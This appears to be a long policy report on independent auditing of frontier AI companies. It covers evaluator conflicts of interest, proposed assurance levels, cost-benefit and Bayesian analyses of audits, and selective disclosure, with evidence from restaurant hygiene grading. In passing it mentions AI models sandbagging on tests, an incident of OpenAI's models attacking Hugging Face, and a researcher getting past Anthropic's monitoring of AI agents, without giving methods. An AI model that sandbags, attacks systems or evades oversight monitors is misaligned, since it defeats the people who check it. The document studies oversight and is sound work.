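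Kalkar and colleagues want to test auditors' skill directly, where possible by hiding test cases in their routine work. They would also license auditors for particular kinds of work. An auditor qualified to examine AI tutors for schools, for instance, wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess a model's hacking ability.

The shortage makes strict independence rules hard to apply. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies that employed them, and if a company is private they may not be able to sell quickly. Excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work, but including them without restrictions would create conflicts of interest. Strict rules make most sense for the people who write the conclusions, with more flexibility for specialists whose work others can check.

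### The 2026 dispute over evaluators' ties

In September 2026, as companies and the White House discussed who should evaluate frontier AI, critics questioned whether the best-known evaluators were independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives saw existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to their links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and whose donors have funded much AI safety research.

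METR, which had investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, attracted particular criticism. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

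METR's reply deals with direct payment, but not with every kind of dependence. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, which is useful support even though it isn't cash. The timing of Christiano's appointment is a good but incomplete answer, because disclosure rules should cover negotiations over a post as well as the appointment. Curi's report contains no evidence that the marriage affected the investigation.

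*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic organisation before running the evaluation group Guidelight. Bak-Coleman also objects that many members get money from the same group of donors.

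AVERI promotes audits but doesn't plan to sell them, yet it still has connections to AI companies and to a business with an interest in audits. Brundage, its co-founder, spent seven years at OpenAI. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic; the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if audits became common; and some current and former employees of frontier labs. AVERI disclosed its funders when it launched and says that none provides most of its money. The list lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show what the donors themselves own.

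Some criticisms of evaluators suggest opposite biases. Having friends or former colleagues at a lab, or investments in it, might make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make it too harsh, or lead it to neglect everyday harms like discrimination. METR published how its researcher got past Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents, which is some evidence against the simplest charge of leniency. But outsiders can't tell from published criticism whether an evaluator left anything out.

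Disclosure and recusal can deal with most financial conflicts, but Kalkar and colleagues say that ideological ones are harder to identify and need more research. They suggest that evaluators state their value judgements and keep a record that links each finding to its evidence. That seems better than excluding people for their beliefs, because another auditor can check the evidence whatever the first one believes. Several evaluators with different funders and views should also examine the most important systems. The alternatives in Curi's report have conflicts too. Elon Musk suggested that US and Chinese labs review each other's models, although they are competitors, and large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for paying clients.

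## Levels of assurance and how to choose between them

Two independent auditors can report the same thing about a company even if one interviewed three managers in a week and the other spent six months tracing decisions through the company's records. An assurance level indicates how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, whether or not the conclusion is favorable. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

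### Limited and reasonable assurance

Professional accountants use two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, applies them to subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's sustainability or its compliance with a law. The levels differ in "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially false. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk but must still do enough work to raise readers' confidence more than trivially.

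The wording of an auditor's opinion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, an auditor might write, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." With limited assurance, the auditor would write only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company has broken it. An auditor who had checked very little could truthfully write the limited opinion, so its value depends on the work the auditor did.

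Suppose a chatbot company claims that its staff review every report of a dangerous answer within 24 hours. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the manager responsible, look at quarterly averages, and accept a plausible explanation for any quarter that looked odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably use monthly data, compare a sample of reports with the system's logs, test whether the alerts work, and ask some complainants when they got a reply. Limited assurance could easily miss a problem at weekends, because the average could be ten hours even if some reports waited three days.

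The IAASB holds that auditors can't ordinarily quantify either level of assurance, and limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable. The IAASB's standard therefore requires a limited assurance report to describe the work and warn readers that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, because the auditor checks samples and relies on judgement.

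Under the standard, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a company can't get around vague criteria by buying a cheaper audit. For example, a promise that a developer "may consider" a pause is hard to audit however much time the auditor has. If the auditor can't get enough evidence for the agreed level, it has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

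### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company, which rules out more abstraction errors (mistaking a part for the whole). The cost estimates below are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
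| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | One evaluation organisation or a small team |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Accredited evaluators, with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |

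An AAL-1 audit covers one AI system. The auditor sends prompts to several versions of the model, reads its chain of thought and can turn off its safety filters. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although it includes token probabilities, which others would count as gray-box. The auditor also runs its own private tests for dangerous abilities, does a limited amount of red-teaming and asks key staff who is responsible for what. The auditor relies on the company's statements for most other facts, including how the model was trained.

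A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss abilities that require skilled elicitation, policies that staff ignore, and anything the company hides. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

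AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices. The auditor gets gray-box access and can remove every safeguard. It sees samples of the training and testing logs, some of the training data, and records of how the company used its computing power. It reads the company's full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging, and checks that customers are using the same model it examined. It compares release checklists and records of decisions with what staff in several departments say happened.

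An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests of dangerous abilities and that the company followed its release procedure. An audit at this level can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between policy and practice. But the auditor assumes that the parts it sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run or a long-running cover-up. The independence rules are stricter than at AAL-1, with cooling-off periods, limits on dependence on one client, and public terms of engagement.

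At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system, process or decision in the company. It has white-box access to every model and can read internal messages about safety as staff write them. Automated tools monitor the models and the use of computing power, while the auditor reviews major decisions, such as exceptions to safety rules, as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. An oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

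An AAL-3 auditor could conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Most attempts at concealment would fail at this level, but a company might still succeed if it compromised the monitoring system or colluded with several other parties, or if someone had tampered with its chips before delivery. Brundage and colleagues therefore think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

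AAL-4 is meant for that sceptic. Brundage and colleagues, who took the idea from arms control, suggest that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety. Several separately chosen teams check the company independently. They inspect its sites at short notice, keep logs that reveal tampering, and use hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running. They also take some chips apart to look for modifications, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. Other experts attack the verification system to find weaknesses. The auditors could determine whether a company had obeyed limits on fine-tuning models for dangerous abilities, even if it had tried to cheat. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

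### Why ruling out deception is a different task

Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly catch mistakes, while those at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to rule out deliberate deception. An auditor can't get from AAL-2 to AAL-3 just by doing more of the same work.

Suppose a company carried out 100 training runs last year and skipped a required safety test in five of them. If it forgot the tests and gives the auditor a complete list of runs, the auditor can check 20 at random and have a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the company leaves those five off the list, the chance is zero, even if the auditor checks all 95 that remain.

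To find the missing runs, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's list, just as EY should have asked Wirecard's bank directly. One method is compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses all its computing power. If the company's chips were busy for 10 million hours and the listed runs explain only 8 million, the other 2 million are unaccounted for. But a company willing to hide a training run might also falsify the chip records, so the highest level includes tamper-evident logs and physical inspections.

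An AAL-1 or AAL-2 report should not reassure anyone whose main worry is that the company is lying. Audits at these levels can still expose a clumsy lie, for instance if an interview contradicts a log, and they may be enough for a customer mainly worried about carelessness.

### How close the higher levels are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. These dates are for when the methods would be ready, and companies might not agree to such audits until much later.

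By December 2026, several parts of AAL-2 existed, including tests for substituted models and METR's work inside Anthropic. But METR's researcher tested only one safeguard, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover the company's own evaluations and release decisions. As of June, the Future of Life Institute had found no public sign of an independent review of such evaluations. A confidential audit may have gone further, so we can't tell from public evidence whether anyone met the target date for AAL-2.

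Early 2027 looks like an optimistic date for AAL-3, mostly for institutional reasons. An AAL-3 audit needs both a funder other than the auditee and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors' work. In November 2026, frontier companies still generally chose and paid their own evaluators, and better monitoring software wouldn't change that.

### What other schemes grade

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for the security of IT products, have seven increasingly rigorous evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). At EAL1, evaluators test the product as customers receive it and don't need the developer's help. At EAL4, they also study the design and part of the implementation, and check that the product resists attackers with somewhat more than basic ability. At EAL6 and EAL7, the product has to resist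 highly capable attackers.

EAL4 is the highest level a developer can probably afford for an existing product line, because higher levels affect how engineers design the product. Frontier AI may have a similar problem. A developer that wants an AAL-3 audit next year would need to start keeping the right records now, since it can't create tamper-evident logs for a training run that has already finished.

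The levels in STAR for AI, a Cloud Security Alliance programme, depend mainly on who does the checking. According to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 fills in a questionnaire about its own security controls, with no outside audit. Software can score the answers and add a badge to the company's public listing, but the company stays at Level 1. Level 2 requires an outside assessment.

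Even two companies at Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme may have had different assessments. When Level 2 launched in November 2025, it built on certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page now also lists routes through ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2, which cover information security more generally. A buyer who cares about AI management should therefore check which route a company took, as well as its level.

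*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers for checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Several contributors, including Brundage, also worked on the AAL paper. In the "minimalist" tier, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents, and compares them directly with the framework. The company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to publish the result, and it doesn't delay any release if it fails the review.

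In the "comprehensive" tier, the accounting firm works with AI and security experts and can also examine internal procedures, staff communications and technical systems. The reviewers turn each promise into specific controls. The controls for a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The middle tier, called "more ambitious", includes staff interviews and a lighter set of controls.

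These tiers combine the quality of the evidence with what the company does about the findings. Homewood and colleagues let companies choose a different tier for each part of the review, though some combinations make little sense, such as hiring an AI evaluation firm when the reviewers will see only organisation charts and board minutes.

Kim and colleagues combine access and compliance in one rating from 1 to 4. A 1 means the assessors didn't get enough access, and a 2 means they did but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. The assessors rate each stage of the system's life separately, and a 1 at any stage makes the overall rating 1. This stops a company from using good results elsewhere to make up for a stage it kept hidden. Combining access and compliance also means a system rated 1 may be safer than one rated 2.

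| Scheme | What a higher grade means | What even the top grade doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | A lower risk that the auditor is wrong | That the criteria are demanding |
| AI Assurance Levels | The auditor verifies more for itself | That the company's risk is low |
| Common Criteria | A more rigorous evaluation of the product | That it has every security feature a buyer needs |
| STAR for AI | An outsider has checked the company's controls | That the model behaves safely |
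| Homewood and colleagues' tiers | A more thorough review and a stronger response | That the safety framework is adequate |
| Kim and colleagues' ratings | Enough access, then better compliance | That the industry's expectations are high enough |

### When a higher level is worth the money

A higher level is worth buying if the extra flaws it finds would have cost more than the audit does. Let q be the share of systems with a serious flaw, d₁ and d₂ the chances that the lower and higher levels find it, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and C the extra cost. The higher level pays when

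q(d₂ − d₁)L > C

For AAL-1 and AAL-2, C might be $0.55 million, which is $1 million minus the $450,000 midpoint of the AAL-1 estimate. The other numbers here are purely illustrative. If 5% of systems have a serious flaw, and AAL-2 raises the chance of finding it from 30% to 60%, then AAL-2 pays when

L > $0.55 million / (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ $37 million

Among 1,000 such systems, 50 would have a serious flaw. AAL-1 audits would find 15 of them and AAL-2 audits would find 30. Finding the extra 15 would cost $550 million, or about $37 million each.

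The same method can compare AAL-1 with no audit. If the company wouldn't have found the flaw by itself, AAL-1 is worth its cost when the avoidable loss exceeds $30 million. With these numbers, AAL-1 is the best choice only for losses between $30 million and $37 million. But small changes to the assumptions greatly change the threshold for AAL-2.

| Change to the example | AAL-2 pays above |
|---|---|
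| None | $37 million |
| The company fixes only half of the flaws that auditors find | $73 million |
| AAL-2 costs $2 million | $103 million |
| AAL-2 finds 40% of flaws, not 60% | $110 million |
| 1% of systems have a serious flaw, not 5% | $183 million |

The cost is the best known of these inputs, but it is still a loose estimate. No reliable figures exist for how many frontier systems have serious flaws or how many of those flaws each level would find. Auditors could estimate detection rates by planting flaws in test models, as *AuditBench* did with hidden behaviours, but real flaws may be harder to find. The avoidable loss is especially uncertain for catastrophes that have never happened.

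The formula also leaves out false alarms. If AAL-2 wrongly flagged an extra 2% of sound systems, and each mistake caused a delay costing $5 million, the threshold would rise from $37 million to $43 million. Deterrence would lower the threshold. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, so a stricter audit might prevent some flaws as well as find them.

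Deterrence makes the formula much less useful for AAL-3. Whether a company hides a training run may depend on its chance of getting caught, so q would change with the audit level. Auditors in a successful AAL-3 regime might find no deception because no company thought it worth trying.

### Objections to assurance levels

A single number can hide important differences between audits. One auditor might have white-box access but conduct no interviews, while another might interview everyone but have only a week, and neither audit fits neatly on the AAL scale. The Common Criteria address this well by defining each level as a published list of components, so readers can see, for example, that the requirement for independent testing stays the same from EAL2 to EAL6. A product can claim extra components on top of a level, but it must meet all of that level's own components.

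An AAL report could follow the same rule by giving the level of the weakest part of the audit and listing any parts that reached a higher one. Auditors could also give several levels in one report, as the IAASB's standard allows. For instance, they might have reasonable assurance that a model's weights are secure but only limited assurance about its biological risks.

Buyers may also treat a low level as a pass. A hospital that sees "AAL-1 audited" on a website could assume that somebody has found the product safe. Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor can't use a symbol unless a written report is readily available, for instance through a link. That helps careful buyers, but others will look only at the symbol and miss the warnings in the report. A better label would include the main limitation, such as "AAL-1: three weeks of testing, company statements largely unchecked".

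High assurance levels could also mislead buyers. Most of the example conclusions that Brundage and colleagues give are favourable, because they expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. If most published AAL-3 reports are favourable, people may mistake "AAL-3" for a safety rating.

A more serious problem is that companies may choose the cheapest level. In the example above, suppose a flaw would cause $200 million of damage, but the developer would bear only $20 million. AAL-2 would be worth $3 million to society (0.05 × 0.30 × $200 million) but only $300,000 to the developer, which would save money by not paying the extra $550,000. Homewood and colleagues' tiers are especially vulnerable to this problem because the company chooses how much to spend, disclose and delay.

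The best solution is for someone other than the audited company to set the minimum level, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which could be defined as those that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Auditors could also refuse to work at too low a level. The IAASB accepts that the consequences of a wrong conclusion can be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. But an auditor that needs the fee may not refuse, and the cheapest level is sometimes the right one for a low-risk system.

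The top levels may never be feasible for a whole company. The highest Common Criteria level, EAL7, is practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit mathematical analysis, whereas a frontier developer has many models, thousands of chips and constantly changing software. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult.

AAL-4 seems more realistic for narrow claims, such as that one data centre hasn't trained a model above an agreed size, so the methods could be useful long before anyone can apply them to a whole company. Defining the top levels has some value even if nobody reaches them. A government negotiating an AI treaty would know that it can't verify the other side's compliance with an AAL-2 audit and needs either better evidence or an agreement that depends less on trust.

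## When publishing an audit result informs outsiders

Most people who rely on an audit never see the auditor's evidence. They see a published result, often just a statement that the system passed. That statement is informative only if an unsafe system would probably have failed. If safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, readers learn nothing from a pass about whether the system is safe.

### What a pass is worth

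Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference a pass should make:

P(flawed | pass) = P(flawed) × P(pass | flawed) / P(pass)

The bar means "given that", so the left-hand side is the chance that a system has a serious flaw given that it passed. Suppose 20% of systems are seriously flawed and 95% of the sound ones pass. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound, and 760 of the sound ones pass. If a lax audit passes 80% of the flawed systems, 160 of them also pass, so the chance that a system that passed has a serious flaw is 160 out of 920, or 17%. If a strict audit passes only 20% of the flawed systems, the chance is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

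Failures are more informative than passes here. A system that fails the lax audit has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and one that fails the strict audit has an 80% chance. A company that publishes only its passes therefore withholds the results that outsiders would learn most from.

Outsiders rarely know how often an auditor passes flawed systems, but its record is a hint, because an auditor that never fails anyone is probably not strict. The New York auditor with no published failures in Gerchick and colleagues' sample has less reassuring passes, because it may have passed every hiring tool or its clients may have kept their failures private.

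### Publishing only the good results

Suppose a developer commissions three strict audits of the same system and publishes one pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, a flawed system has a 49% chance of passing at least one audit (1 − 0.8³), and a sound system almost always passes at least one. After the published pass, there is still an 11% chance that the system has a serious flaw, compared with 5% if the developer had commissioned only one audit.

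Outsiders would learn much more if the developer published all three results.

| What outsiders see | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| One pass, and they know that the developer may be hiding two other results | 11% |
| Three passes | 0.2% |
| Two passes and one failure | 15% |
| One pass and two failures | 93% |

A developer with one pass and two failures has good reason to think its system is dangerous, but outsiders who see only the pass and assume it was the only audit would put the chance that it is dangerous at 5%. In practice, auditors use similar methods and may miss the same flaws, so three passes would be less reassuring than they appear in the table.

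Even with a single audit, a developer can be selective by leaving the worst findings out of its account. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation publishes information or meets formal metrics that make it look safe without making it much safer. The paper recommends third-party audits as one remedy. That seems right only if the developer can't choose which of the auditor's findings to publish.

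### Why silence might be bad news

Economists have long had an argument that hiding bad results shouldn't work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled buyers who expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year. Applied to audits, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Every company has an audit result, and buyers know this.
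2. A company can publish its true result at no cost, but can't publish a false one.
3. Buyers understand the results and will pay more for a safer system.
4. Buyers take silence as a sign of a bad result.
5. Every company except the worst is therefore better off publishing.

Suppose audit scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each company scores 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The silent companies now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the average falls to 12.5. This continues until every company with a score above 0 has a reason to publish. Economists call this "unraveling".

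From October 2011, restaurant inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether to post the resulting letter grade online. Posting was free, the inspector set the grade, and the county's website marked restaurants that declined as "not participating". *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A.

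Among A restaurants, the cleaner ones were less likely to post their grades. Bederson and colleagues think the best explanation is "countersignalling", in which the very best stay silent to distinguish themselves from restaurants that are eager to prove they are good. A famous AI developer might similarly feel that it has no need to publish an audit. (Maricopa's website still showed the detailed violations, so restaurants had less to gain or lose from the letter grade than AI companies would from an audit result.)

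Buyers also aren't always suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of AI systems are unlikely to get such feedback about rare, serious flaws.

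#### Where the argument breaks down for AI

The least realistic premise for AI audits is that every company has a result. Suppose half of the flawed companies and half of the sound ones have had one strict audit, and companies publish only passes. A company that publishes nothing may be hiding a failure or may never have hired an auditor, so the chance that it has a serious flaw rises only from 20% to 30%. If one in ten companies in each group has been audited, the chance rises to just 21%. A company can also avoid bad news by not commissioning an audit, and then it can honestly say that it has nothing to publish.

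Buyers can't easily compare audit results. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that auditors need to disclose their scope and methods so that people can understand and compare audits. Without that disclosure, a company that pays for a thorough audit may get no more credit from buyers than a competitor that paid for a quick one.

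Publishing also has disadvantages for the company, which may have to remove sensitive details, reveal something useful to rivals or give evidence to people who want to sue it. Suppose these are equivalent to losing 20 points in the earlier example. A company that scored 40 would then get 20 by publishing. It would also get 20 by staying silent, because silent companies' scores now range from 0 to 40 and average 20. Unraveling stops there, so buyers can't distinguish a silent company that scored 39 from one that scored 2.

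### Why a certifier may reveal little

Certifiers, like the companies they audit, choose how much to reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that in some markets a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

The same scores show why this can be profitable. Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores and each point is worth $1 to a buyer. Its best fee is $25, which only companies scoring above 50 will pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 for each company in the market. Now suppose it gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that an uncertified company has a score of 0. Every company will then pay up to $50 for a certificate. At that fee, the certifier earns four times as much, although buyers learn nothing about which certified companies are better.

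Real certifiers often reveal little. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products, typically keeps exact results confidential and gives companies a pass/fail label. This may sometimes help buyers by leading more companies to publish a result. If publishing costs 20 points, a company that scored 30 would keep an exact score private but would publish a pass showing that it scored at least 20.

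Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Few firms are qualified to audit AI systems, so competition may not help much here. More competition could even make things worse if companies choose their auditors and buyers can't recognise a lenient one.

The result also changes when companies can improve their products. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that certifiers then have to reveal some information, because a company that gets the same certificate whatever it does has no incentive to improve. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) likewise finds that a certifier can raise quality, though not to the level that companies would choose if buyers knew everything. This assumption fits AI better, since developers decide how much to spend on safety.

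### Evidence from restaurant hygiene grades

Bederson and colleagues cite salad dressings as an example of what compulsory disclosure can change. Before a 1990 US law on nutrition labelling, many low-fat dressings had a nutrition label but most fattier ones didn't. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that well-designed disclosure and certification generally improve product quality. It also warns that AI companies can be selective about which benchmark results they publish.

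The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in January 1998. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. The paper also estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

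The estimate for hospital admissions now looks doubtful. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state before the cards arrived. Cases then fell across the region, including in counties that didn't change their grading. In 1998 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, they found a similar apparent effect.

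Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation because salmonella was already declining before 1998.

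Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in admissions to rule out more lenient grading by inspectors once the cards went up. Without that fall, the higher scores are weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. The revenue finding still suggests that customers respond to a simple grade they can see at the door.

More recent evidence from the UK shows that customers are more likely to see ratings where display is compulsory. In 2025, mystery shoppers for the Food Standards Agency found hygiene ratings on display at 95% of food businesses in Wales and 92% in Northern Ireland, where the law requires it, and at 70% in England, where display is voluntary. In England, 81% of businesses with the top rating of 5 displayed it, compared with 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of those rated 3.

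English customers can't infer much from a missing sticker. Only 3% of food businesses in England have a rating from 0 to 2. About 82% of these display no sticker, compared with 30% of all businesses, so a business without one has roughly an 8% chance of a low rating (0.03 × 0.82 / 0.30). A sticker can also mislead. The agency's separate audit of 413 low-rated English businesses found stickers at 71, but only one was valid. Most of the 71 seemed to be displaying ratings from earlier inspections. An AI company could similarly advertise an audit of a model it no longer sells, unless the published result has an expiry date that customers can check.

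Customers also need to see the information when they choose. All UK ratings and the details of Maricopa's inspections are on public websites, but few diners are likely to look them up. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp, a review site, reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants with the warning were less likely to get another warning.

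These findings partly support requiring companies to publish AI audit results in a standard format. But health inspectors work for the government, arrive unannounced and apply the same rules to every kitchen. A compulsory AI grade would be much less informative if the company chose both the auditor and the criteria.

### The case against publishing everything

A full audit report could help attackers. If it included a prompt that gets past a chatbot's filters, readers could use that prompt until the company fixed the problem. Details about pathogens may stay dangerous permanently. Brundage and colleagues add that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. For example, a list of the servers that hold a model's weights would be more useful to a thief than to a hospital buying the model.

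Even a report with no technical secrets could encourage a race between developers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its system and can publish a warning. The warning helps people protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the developer has made progress and speed up its own work. Developers with a large lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Suppose half of the developers with a dangerous finding are far ahead, and they publish 20% of the time while the others publish 60%. By Bayes' rule, a rival that sees a warning should estimate a 25% chance that it came from a developer that is far ahead, rather than 50%.

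In Ding's model, paying developers to publish warnings produces more of them, but under some conditions also makes a rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to react to each public warning, because some advanced developers use that channel instead. When a developer's only reward for warning people is a lower risk of an accident, Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they may provoke rivals, so the model doesn't support general secrecy.

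This argument is theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that we can't tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. The danger seems smaller for audits of companies that already advertise their models' abilities, but an audit of an unreleased model could give rivals their first evidence of a breakthrough.

Staff may also be less candid with an auditor if what they say could be made public. The software industry group BSA told NTIA that requiring companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough, and an insurers' association made a similar point. Both groups represent companies that might have to publish, but staff do have a reason to hold back, because an engineer who writes "this safeguard doesn't work" creates evidence for a future lawsuit. This is a better argument for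 keeping interview notes and internal assessments private than for withholding the auditor's conclusions.

Publishing the tests can also spoil them, because developers can train models to pass them. If this raised the share of flawed systems that pass from 20% to 80%, the strict audit in the earlier example would become the lax one, and a system that passed would still have a 17% chance of a serious flaw. Auditors must therefore keep some tests private. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats how much to withhold as a policy choice that researchers can study in simulations. Auditors could publish old tests after replacing them, so that other experts can check their work.

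### A full report for some and a summary for everyone

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside experts can't find mistakes in evidence they never see, and a company is less likely to misrepresent an audit if anyone can read it. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's leaders, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to the public. This works well for keeping dangerous details and trade secrets private, since a buyer can learn that an auditor got past a filter without learning how.

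Publishing a summary of an audit does little to prevent selective publication if the company writes the summary. Giving the full report to the board may not help, because the board may already know about a problem and prefer to keep it quiet. Giving the full report to a regulator helps only if the regulator has the staff to read it and the power to act. It also doesn't help foreign customers, who may have no reason to trust that regulator.

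For the compromise to inform outsiders, the auditor should write or at least sign the summary, which should include the overall conclusion and every serious failure. If the auditor has to leave something out, they should say what kind of information is missing and whether it would make the result look worse. If a flaw is dangerous to reveal, the company could have a fixed period to repair it before the auditor publishes the finding.

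Outsiders also need to know which audits took place. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, partly so that nobody can hide the ones with disappointing results. A public register of AI audits could work the same way, listing each audit when the contract begins and adding the outcome at the end, even if the company cancels the work. Outsiders could then see when a developer that advertises one pass has also failed two audits.

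A register might discourage some companies from commissioning audits, because they would have to reveal a failed one. Voluntary registration would also leave out the companies with the most to hide. But with a complete register, buyers could at least tell a company that had never hired an auditor from one that was hiding an audit result.

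## What a public audit report must contain

A public register would tell outsiders that an audit took place. To use the result, they also need to know what the auditor examined and what the auditor's conclusion covers. If a report leaves out any of the items below, even a careful reader can misinterpret the result.

| What the report should include | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
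|---|---|
| The criteria, word for word | The standard was demanding, when the company wrote it for itself |
| The systems and their exact versions | The finding covers the product they use |
| The dates of the work and the period it covers | An old result describes the current system |
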